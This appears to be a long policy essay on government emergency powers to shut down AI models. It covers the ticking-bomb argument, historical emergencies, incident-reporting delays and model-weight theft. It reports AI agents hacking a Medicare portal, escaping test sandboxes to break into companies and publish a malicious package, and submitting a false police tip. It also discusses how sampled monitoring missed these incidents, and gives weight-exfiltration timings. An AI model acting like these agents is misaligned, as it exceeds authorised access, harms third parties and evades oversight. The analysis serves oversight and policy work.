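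A company can keep even a well-tested switch from working, but automatic controls still help when executives are reluctant to act, because the system stops unless someone intervenes. An executive who has to order a shutdown can let an incident continue simply by waiting for more information. If the shutdown is automatic, the executive has to override it to keep the system running, and answer for that decision later. Emergency orders then have a smaller role, in cases where a company overrides its own controls, no control was designed for the incident, or the harm has moved beyond the company's reach.

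### What would decide between the two views

The case for emergency orders would be much stronger if there were a clear example of an operator that knew about an incident, could have stopped it in time and chose not to. In that example, an order would also have had to arrive early enough to help, and someone would have had to obey it, perhaps the company, facing a large fine, or its cloud provider.

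The Fable 5 dispute is not a clear example, because the two sides disagreed about whether there was any serious danger. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face qualifies only if the developer knew what its agents were doing and let them continue.

I would not take the lack of a clear example as proof that operators can be trusted to stop.

Operators write most of the early accounts of their own incidents, and a company that knowingly let an agent keep running would have a strong incentive to describe the delay as an investigation. The guidance tells operators to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, which would make such a claim easier to check. Investigators could compare the time of the first internal alert with the time of the shutdown and ask what the company's leaders were doing in between.

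## The case that urgency itself is the danger

The two positions described so far assume that the emergency is real. A third group of critics starts from the possibility that nothing needs stopping. An official who says that only hours remain is also implying that nobody has time to check. The official may have invented the urgency, but sincere fear can also keep people from checking.

### The ticking bomb

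Philosophers worked out much of this criticism in a debate about torture. In the standard story, police have caught a man who has hidden a bomb in a city. It will explode soon, he won't say where it is, and torture would make him talk. Many people who hear the story conclude that the police should torture him. To get there, they have to accept five premises:

1. The threat is certain. There is a bomb, and this man knows where it is.
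2. The deadline is known, and it leaves too little time for slower methods.
3. The measure is effective, so he will give a true answer in time.
4. No alternative exists, such as evacuating the city.
5. The exception stays an exception, and the police won't torture the next suspect on weaker grounds.

The philosopher Henry Shue conceded in *Torture* (1978) that he could not call torture impermissible in a case exactly like this one, but he denied that much follows from this, because "artificial cases make bad ethics". In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he explained that the case is artificial partly because it assumes things that real cases lack, such as certainty that the police have the right man and that he will tell the truth promptly. It also leaves out the need for somebody to maintain an organisation that knows how to torture, and that organisation won't sit idle until the perfect case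 arises.

David Luban, a legal philosopher, pressed the same point in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). Real interrogators may not know whether there is a bomb, or which of their many prisoners knows anything about it, so they are weighing certain suffering against a chance of learning something useful. Luban also objects that the ticking-bomb story presents torture as one desperate decision by one person. A government that permits torture needs trained staff, rules and lawyers, so people who agree to the single decision end up with a standing practice.

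Israel's experience supports him. In 1987 an official commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, approved "a moderate measure of physical pressure" in interrogations, relying partly on ticking-bomb reasoning. By 1998 the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the security service was torturing about 85% of the Palestinians it interrogated, or at least 850 people a year, and there cannot have been that many ticking bombs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the service had no authority to use these methods, though it left open whether an interrogator could plead necessity afterwards.

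Defenders of emergency measures can reply that an order can be justified without certainty. Suppose that shutting down an AI model would cost $500 million and has a 1% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $1 billion, twice the cost, so the order looks worthwhile. If the estimates are right, this is a much better argument for emergency orders than the ticking bomb. But a government that followed it would issue about 99 unnecessary orders for every one that prevented a disaster. Shutdowns would become routine, and officials could choose among many small risks when deciding whom to shut down. When an order prevented nothing, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it had been an honest false alarm or a pretext.

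The comparison with torture is limited. Torture does lasting harm to a person, and many people think nothing could justify it, whereas a company can switch a model back on. An unnecessary shutdown may be expensive, and dangerous if a hospital depends on the model, but governments already accept similar consequences when they ground a type of aircraft after a crash. Shue and Luban therefore give us a reason not to design the power to issue AI emergency orders around the one imagined case in which every premise is true, but not a reason to reject such orders altogether.

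### Thinking before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, objects to a different step in the argument. She describes how governments go from claiming that they must act quickly to claiming that everyone must stop deliberating. She accepts that some emergencies require speed, but argues that people can deliberate beforehand and build the results into procedures and practised habits.

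One of her examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Doctors spent years testing and arguing about the steps, and a trained bystander can now begin them in seconds. Other examples are communities that agree in advance how they will help one another in a disaster, and Switzerland, which built enough shelters for its whole population. She also treats the American constitutional rule that Congress declares war as a procedure written *for* emergencies. She mainly criticizes the arrangement that lets a president order a nuclear launch alone, with no part for Congress or the public in the decision. The usual justification is speed, but governments had decades to design something else.

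Her argument gives some support to the AI shutdown bills, since Congress would be writing the rules before the emergency. However, in her examples people prepare to make the right decision, and a law can leave out that preparation. If a statute names the official who may act on an "imminent" risk but doesn't say what evidence would show one, most of the thinking still has to be done during the emergency.

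Preparation has limits too. Bystanders can learn resuscitation because hearts stop in much the same way every time, but an AI incident may not resemble anything officials have rehearsed, and then somebody will have to improvise. Scarry's argument is most useful for the parts of a response officials can foresee, such as who must see the evidence, how long an order lasts and who can cancel it.

### Applying the premises to an AI emergency order

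An AI emergency order depends on weaker versions of the same five premises. The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good test because officials claimed they had to act within hours.

The threat was disputed. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it exposed a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The public could not check either account because the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* points out.

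The deadline is even harder to defend. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes, but the formal directive arrived almost three hours after that time ran out, and users kept their access for seven and a half hours after the deadline. Officials who expected a disaster that afternoon would presumably have moved faster. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone was harmed in that time, although the jailbreak could have been dangerous without causing harm on the first day. The delay and the lack of reported harm suggest that officials set the deadline to put pressure on the company, and not as an estimate of how long a shutdown would remain useful.

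The shutdown may also have been ineffective, or even harmful. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models did the same things, which casts doubt on the shutdown's benefit. The policy institute CEPA argues that the order hurt network defenders, who had also been using the models. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had found weaknesses by asking the kinds of questions defenders ask. If she is right, officials could not have blocked the dangerous use without also blocking a protective one.

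Officials called the directive a last resort, but two weeks later they let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, so a narrower measure was possible, at least after some preparation. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for assessing such risks and of proportionate remedies. An official with only one measure available can truthfully say that there was no alternative, even though the government could have prepared one years earlier.

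The exception began to turn into a practice within a day, when an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not dare to defy the White House. The Commerce Department had most likely used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says this expanded laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it.

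DW reports that the Commerce Secretary lifted the order once Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security. The conditions may be sensible, but officials obtained them while the company's best products were offline, without first having to show anyone outside the government that the original danger was real.

### Four emergencies and what people learned later

On the night of 27 February 1933, six days before a German election, a fire gutted the parliament's chamber. Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian police, called it the signal for a communist uprising. The next day President Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, let the police detain people without charge, and allowed the national government to take over the powers of the states. The supposedly imminent uprising never came. Police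 had arrested a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene, and historians still argue about whether he acted alone. In December a German court acquitted the four other communists accused of the fire. The decree remained in force until 1945.

The Gulf of Tonkin resolution followed a reported attack that didn't happen. On 4 August 1964, the crews of two American destroyers reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. One of the ships really had been attacked two days earlier. Within hours the commander at the scene cabled that many of the reported torpedoes were doubtful, and recommended evaluating the reports completely before taking any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that night anyway. He also wanted Congress to show its support immediately, and on 7 August it authorised him to take "all necessary measures" against further aggression. The vote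 was 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate.

Johnson's officials had drafted a similar resolution months before the incident, which only gave them an occasion to ask Congress for one. In a study that the National Security Agency released in 2005, Robert Hanyok, a historian at the agency, concluded that there had been no attack on 4 August and that intelligence staff had withheld most of the intercepted messages indicating this. The resolution authorized years of war, and Congress could have waited a few weeks for the evidence, though there may be a case for returning fire before an inquiry is complete.

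The USA PATRIOT Act is a more mixed case because the danger was real. Terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and officials had good reason to fear another attack. Attorney General John Ashcroft asked Congress to grant new powers within about a week. Congress took longer, but President Bush still signed the act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. Part of the act met a real need by lowering legal barriers that had made it harder for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share what they knew.

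Other parts had much less to do with the emergency. The act gave investigators nationwide authority to search a home and tell the occupant later. In the 2013 fiscal year they made 11,129 requests connected with such searches, and only 51 concerned terrorism, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's analysis of official figures. The government also used section 215, on business records, to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no threat to the United States in which this collection had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress had passed urgent repairs and many other powers together under one deadline. It gave many of the surveillance powers an expiry date but made most of those powers permanent in 2006, so the expiry dates did little to separate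 the urgent repairs from the rest.

South Korea's legislature overturned a claimed emergency within hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, saying he had to protect the country from North Korea's communist forces and from "anti-state forces" at home. A military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the press under military control. Soldiers entered the Assembly building, but 190 members got inside and voted unanimously at about 1 a.m. to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office, finding that there had been no emergency of the kind the constitution requires. Prosecutors later accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, which he denied.

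These cases are notorious, so we can't infer from them how often officials exaggerate. On 11 September itself, about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Roughly 4,500 aircraft landed, and airlines began flying again two days later. The order was fast, drastic and based on very incomplete information, but it remained an exception. It burdened nearly everyone and gave officials no lasting advantage, so they had strong reason to lift it. An order against a single AI company is different because its rivals may benefit and officials gain bargaining power.

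Officials don't always declare an emergency when they have the chance. In November 2026, outages and attacks disrupted Microsoft, the aviation agency and CNN within days of one another. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said investigators had found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Vice President Vance told Fox News he didn't expect a crisis.

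### What the statistics can show

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. This is a relative increase. If the ordinary risk of erosion were 4% in a given year, for example, it would rise to 7%, and most states of emergency would still pass without democratic decline.

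The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied when governments declare states of emergency. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) treats a declaration as a choice in which a government weighs the powers it would gain against the obstacles in its constitution. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020) found that more terrorist attacks made a declaration more likely, but that governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that governments expect the measure to be unpopular. An attack is just as dangerous in an election year, so political convenience seems to influence the decision as well as danger. Repression generally increased after a declaration.

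About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and some give the executive far more power than others. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died from natural disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. They had expected stronger powers to help governments save lives. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

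In all of these studies, the effect of emergency powers is hard to separate from the reasons for using them. Governments declare emergencies when something has already gone wrong, and a war or an insurgency can damage a democracy even if no emergency is declared. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step, in which case the declaration is a symptom of the decline. Countries with strong emergency powers may also have poorer public services or a history of military rule, which would raise the death toll after an earthquake regardless of their constitutions. Researchers can adjust statistically only for differences they can measure.

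The studies also count only formal declarations, so they miss cases where a government uses an ordinary law in an extraordinary way, as the Commerce Department did in June. And some formal emergencies change very little in daily life. The United States had dozens in force in 2025, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, and many of them serve mainly as a basis for sanctions. This is decent evidence that temporary measures tend to last, but it does little to show that each one harms democracy.

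A state of emergency that suspends civil liberties across a country is also much broader than an order to switch off one company's model. The 75% figure can't be applied to AI shutdown orders. The finding about election years may apply more easily, because it concerns how officials choose when to use a power, and a minister deciding when to restrict an AI company would face similar temptations.

### Posner and Vermeule's reply

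The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that critics of emergency powers compare executives with an imaginary alternative. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, because it can act quickly and in secret and has better information. They claim only that nobody else judges emergencies better. A judge knows less than the officials whose order is under review, and may be just as frightened. Legislators are slow, or they hurry and approve whatever the executive wants. A court may also cause deaths by blocking a necessary measure, an error that critics of government overreaction tend to forget.

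Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergency powers only accumulate. If every crisis had left Americans permanently less free, they would have very little freedom by now, yet they have more legal protection than they had during the Civil War or the First World War. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more effectively than statutes do. A president who wants people to believe an emergency is real has a reason to disclose evidence or involve political opponents.

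The Tonkin vote is good evidence for their view of legislatures. Congress had a chance to examine a false claim, and only two members voted against acting on it. The Fable 5 episode also gives them some support. The company and the officials settled the shutdown themselves, without a judge ending it. Rozenshtein observed at the time that the government had its own reason to hurry, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

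South Korea is the best evidence that a legislature can check a president's claim of emergency within hours. Legislators rejected martial law in about two and a half hours, and they judged the emergency better than the president did. They could do this because the constitution obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, which gave them one clear question, and because they could see without secret intelligence that the country was calm. In an AI emergency, the evidence would be technical and perhaps classified, and a legislature might have little choice but to trust officials.

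Even then, the executive is partly responsible for its advantage in information. Moussouris gave Axios an opinion by the day after the directive because Anthropic had shown her the evidence. One expert's opinion is not a ruling, and the company with the most to gain had chosen her. But her example suggests that outsiders can assess such a claim in about a day if they have the evidence. A panel of experts with security clearances, appointed before any emergency, could do the same without the conflict of interest.

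Posner and Vermeule's argument also weakens as time passes. The need for speed is a reason to let officials act first, but not to let them keep an order in place for months. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless the legislature keeps renewing them, first by a simple majority and then by 60%, 70% and finally 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority can grant the first extension of a state of emergency and every later one needs 60%. Under such a rule, officials can still respond at once to a real emergency, but those who have exaggerated one will find it harder each time to renew their powers.

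### Who fears abuse of the AI bills

Objections to the 2026 shutdown proposals are often grouped together, but only some concern abuse. Bill Gates doubted that the threat exists, telling NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so he would rather have mandatory monitoring. Senator Rand Paul worried that a bill by Senator John Kennedy was too broad. When he blocked it in September, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

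Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, comes closer to warning of abuse, though he doesn't describe a particular one. He told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the AI Kill Switch Act immediately against a cyber intrusion, and that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to cause unforeseen problems. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a power and when doing so would be justified.

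The most specific suspicion is that the government used the June directive to single out Anthropic, which Just Security reports as speculation. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was still fighting that decision in court. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. The administration says no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Both accounts fit the public facts. This is a serious problem, because the public can't tell whether an order is honest or vindictive if the government doesn't have to publish its reasons.

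Lieu answers that the June episode proves the need for his bill, because officials had no defined risk thresholds and no step between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," and Scarry would agree. His answer to critics who fear improvisation is convincing, because officials can already restrict a model under an unsuitable law and will keep that power if Congress does nothing.

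This is a weaker answer to those who fear bad faith. The bill's triggers and its requirement that orders be proportionate would give a court standards for judging an order, but the company would still take its first objection to the secretary who issued it. Publishing the reasons early, with secret details removed, would make it riskier for an official to act on a pretext. An automatic expiry date would also help, provided that renewing an order were harder than issuing it.

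Kennedy's bill avoids most of this problem by leaving the switch with the companies, so a secretary couldn't use it to punish a firm. The drawback is that a secretary also couldn't make a reluctant firm use it.

Some supporters have also used urgency to argue for the bills themselves. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass his bill this year because AI models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026). When Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, Kennedy refused, saying that another study could cause further delay. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, disagreed and said that AI legislation can't be rushed. Lieu and Kennedy may be right that Congress uses studies to avoid decisions. Still, people are supposed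 to think through a shutdown law in advance, and spending a few more weeks on its triggers and expiry dates would do little harm compared with discovering their faults during an emergency.

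## How soon governments learn of an AI incident

Emergency orders are useful only if officials hear about an incident while there is still something to stop. In the best-documented cases of 2026, officials heard too late because companies took weeks or months to notice what their own models had done, and OpenAI then waited about four more weeks before telling the government concerned.

### The recorded lags

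The fullest record comes from Australia, whose government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about one break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that on 19 June an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal while researching medical spending. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, and it emailed the agency on 10 September.

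The usual figure for this delay is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count runs from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the break-in and at least 29 more to email the agency.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates when the company found the tip and told the police.

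Two other cases involved private companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. Google's Gemini also broke into three companies during tests by Irregular, the security firm that ran the Claude tests.

| Incident | First act | Company knew | Affected body told | Detection lag | Discovery to notice |
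|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Claude intrusions (earliest) | April | 24 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Gemini intrusions | May | Late July at the latest | No date given | Up to 3 months | Unknown |

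The last column gives a notification lag only for the Medicare portal and the police tip, where the affected body was part of a government. A Google spokesperson said the company had notified the authorities, but Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* gives no date for the notification. The four months that people quote for Gemini run from the intrusions in May to September, when Google publicly confirmed them after a newspaper report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July. Google said it did not need to announce the intrusions because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself each time.

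Manifold Security, an AI security company, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful act and the company's disclosure. This figure measures public disclosure, and governments may have heard earlier. It excludes incidents that are still secret, so the true median could be longer.

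### Why the companies took so long to notice

Anthropic found the incidents in its cyber tests quickly once it looked for them. It started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had found all three by the next day. OpenAI found the Medicare activity in a similar review, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Before then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. A random check of 5% of those runs would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six.

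Anthropic has since built an automated filter meant to detect a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works as intended, it could cut the time it takes to detect such escapes from months to seconds. Other behaviour may be harder to recognise. A model sent the false police tip through a web form, without needing to escape, and Anthropic didn't find it until late September, although Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company had been reviewing transcripts since July.

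### After the email arrived

OpenAI emailed its warning at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began dealing with the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They tested for the weakness after the weekend, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day, about 135 hours after the email arrived. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident four days later.

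This case illustrates how little an emergency power can add. Services Australia controlled the portal and could switch it off at any time, and its executives agreed to do so two days before they briefed the minister's advisers. The executives needed the information sooner, and an emergency order could not have supplied it. Staff had rated the impact as low, however, so the case is not a fair test of how fast Australia would respond to a catastrophe.

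For about four weeks, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government server that the government didn't know about. The agent had apparently finished with the portal long before then, but the weakness it had used was still there, and somebody else could have found it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia start looking for the weakness.

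### When each legal clock starts

A reporting deadline can help governments learn of an incident sooner. Europe's main rule for AI developers is the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, and the 2022 cyber reporting law applies to companies that run critical infrastructure.

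| Rule or proposal | Status | Deadline | Clock starts when the company… |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | learns that its model was involved |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred |
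| US cyber reporting law | Awaiting final rule | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | reasonably believes an incident occurred (or pays) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days | becomes aware of a covered incident |
| Ortega's incident regime | Proposal | 24 hours | discovers the incident |

Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would reportedly allow seven days to report an incident. On 9 October, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, but *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) mentions no deadline.

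Apart from the ransom rule's, all the deadlines in the table run from when the company knows or believes something, so none of them limits how long the company takes to detect an incident. If OpenAI had first noticed the Medicare break-in on 12 August and had owed Australia a report, the most lenient rule in the table, with a 15-day deadline, would have required it by 27 August, 69 days after the break-in. The strictest rule, with a 24-hour deadline, would have required it by 13 August, two weeks earlier but still 55 days after the break-in.

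When a report is due also depends on what starts the clock. If the clock starts only when a company "determines" that an incident occurred, the company can postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. A "reasonable belief" standard starts the clock while some doubt remains. American securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material to investors. To limit postponement, the rules also require companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

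Many incidents fall outside these rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a thief copying its most dangerous model might therefore not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. The EU code is better because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

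The U.S. House of Representatives' Kill Switch bill has a different gap. It excludes structured testing, and this exclusion might cover all four cases in the table of lags, because they began in tests or evaluations. A company unsure whether it had to report could spend a long time taking legal advice.

### Fifteen days to report, hours to act

The same bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order an immediate shutdown but give the company up to 15 days to report the incident that justified it. A frightened company could report on the first day, but it would probably also switch off its model when asked. Emergency orders matter most when a company doesn't want to stop, and such a company has a strong reason to wait the full 15 days.

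The penalties make this worse. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for reporting late and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Hiding an incident would therefore be cheaper than defying the secretary, at least until the incident was discovered.

Someone other than the AI company might discover an incident. The research lab Transluce found that apparent OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website, as Common Dreams reports, and OpenAI confirmed it. Victims, employees and intelligence agencies can also report incidents, but a government that depends on these sources can't count on hearing within hours.

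Slow reporting doesn't count against giving governments emergency powers, and supporters of those powers can argue that it is a reason to speed up the reports. A sensible law would require a brief alert within hours for any serious ongoing incident and allow weeks for the full explanation. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is a step in this direction, though it covers only danger of death or serious injury.

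However, faster reporting would have removed only a small part of most of these delays. If Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police as soon as it discovered the tip, they would have learned of it after 72 days instead of 81. The nine days Anthropic actually took were six fewer than the Kill Switch bill would allow. Spending money on monitoring agents as they work would probably speed up the government's reaction more than a stricter deadline would.

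Very short deadlines can also bring officials more reports than they can handle. Common Dreams relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. An agency that received all of these within 24 hours of discovery could easily overlook the one that mattered. Services Australia's inbox had this problem on a small scale because it attracted hoaxes. A tiered rule reduces the volume, but the company must then judge an incident's severity while knowing very little about it.

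### Whether people would notice the worst incidents at once

A more direct reply is that the recorded incidents, such as a spam message to the police that nobody noticed, were too minor to be representative. Everyone would notice a blackout, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed a much larger attack on it within a week. The record is also biased towards long lags, because a review of old transcripts turns up incidents that people missed at the time, and would never include an agent that an engineer caught within a minute.

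This reply is convincing for attacks that break things people rely on, but much weaker for theft and for agents that hide. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the theft can go unnoticed, and an AI system trying to escape its overseers would have good reason to avoid detection. In the most serious of the intrusions that Anthropic found, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until it contacted them.

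Governments may also notice the damage before they know that an AI system caused it. Grid engineers would see a blackout within seconds, but an order to an AI company would be useless until investigators knew which company's model had caused the blackout. Until then, the engineers would have to contain the attack with their own controls.

Automatic controls can sometimes limit the harm from an incident without anyone understanding it. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. Anthropic learned of the incident only in its July review. The removal stopped new downloads, but Claude had already stolen a security company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

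### A record of detection times

Public disclosures are too incomplete to show how soon people notice serious incidents. Manifold found that only 24% of its 59 cases came with a full account of the root cause. A useful record would give the times of six events in each incident: the first harmful act, the first automatic alert, a person's first understanding of what was happening, the first message to a government, its arrival with an official able to act, and the end of the harm. It would also include near-misses and incidents that companies caught at once, since leaving them out makes detection look slower than it is. Companies would have to log these times as events happened, because ExecutiveGov notes that investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI incident afterwards, as the same system can behave differently under similar conditions.

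The most informative cases would be severe incidents that were still doing damage when somebody noticed them. They would show whether operators usually stop the damage within minutes or let it continue for hours. If the damage was usually complete before anyone noticed, governments should focus on prevention and monitoring.

Severe incidents are rare, so this evidence could take years to accumulate. Drills would produce some of it sooner. Without warning the staff on duty, a company could have an agent copy a worthless file made to look like model weights, or contact a forbidden server that the company owns. An independent auditor would then measure how long it took for someone to notice and how long it took to reach the right official by phone.

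## What can still be done in the hours after model weights are stolen

If the police recover a stolen painting, the thief no longer has it. Model weights are different because the thief takes a copy, and Wasil and colleagues write that weights cannot be "unreleased". This is true even if the police catch the thief. Officers could wipe every computer they found and still be unable to show that no other copy existed. (An encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key, but the developer has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model.)

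### How long the copying takes

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing 8 trillion by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the number of seconds the thief needs to copy them.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Full terabyte | Compressed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
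| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |

One terabyte is an assumption and may be too low. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describes OpenAI's weights as trillions of numbers. A trillion numbers take up one terabyte at one byte each and two terabytes at two bytes each, so a leading model could be several times larger. But a thief can also compress the file before sending it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines this danger. The table's compression to a tenth of the original size is only an illustration.

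Staff can stop the theft only until the transfer ends, and some of that time passes before they detect it. If a transfer takes 2.2 hours and an alarm goes off after 1.5 hours, they have about 40 minutes left to stop it. A thief can send the file slowly so that it blends in with ordinary traffic, which gives staff more time to stop the theft but makes them less likely to notice it.

Most governments would hear about the theft after the transfer had finished. Even under Ortega's proposed deadline of 24 hours from discovery, which is stricter than current rules for weight theft, a company could report on time after the whole file had been copied, unless the connection was slower than about 93 megabits a second. An emergency order would add little anyway. A company may want to keep a profitable model running, but it has no commercial reason to let a thief finish copying it. It might hesitate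 if stopping the transfer meant disconnecting a whole data centre and its customers, so it should decide beforehand who can approve that.

Cutting the connection is worthwhile even late in the transfer, because a model missing a large part of its weights probably won't work, although a skilled thief might repair one missing only a small part. The thief may also try to copy the rest later, so staff have to find and close the way in.

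### Making theft slower

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, is still usually the starting point for this subject. It described 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and attacking suppliers, and set out five levels of security. The highest level was meant to withstand the most capable states when stealing the weights was a top priority for them. RAND warned that if AI advanced rapidly, companies would need to start investing immediately to have enough security in time. Its recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for disloyal employees.

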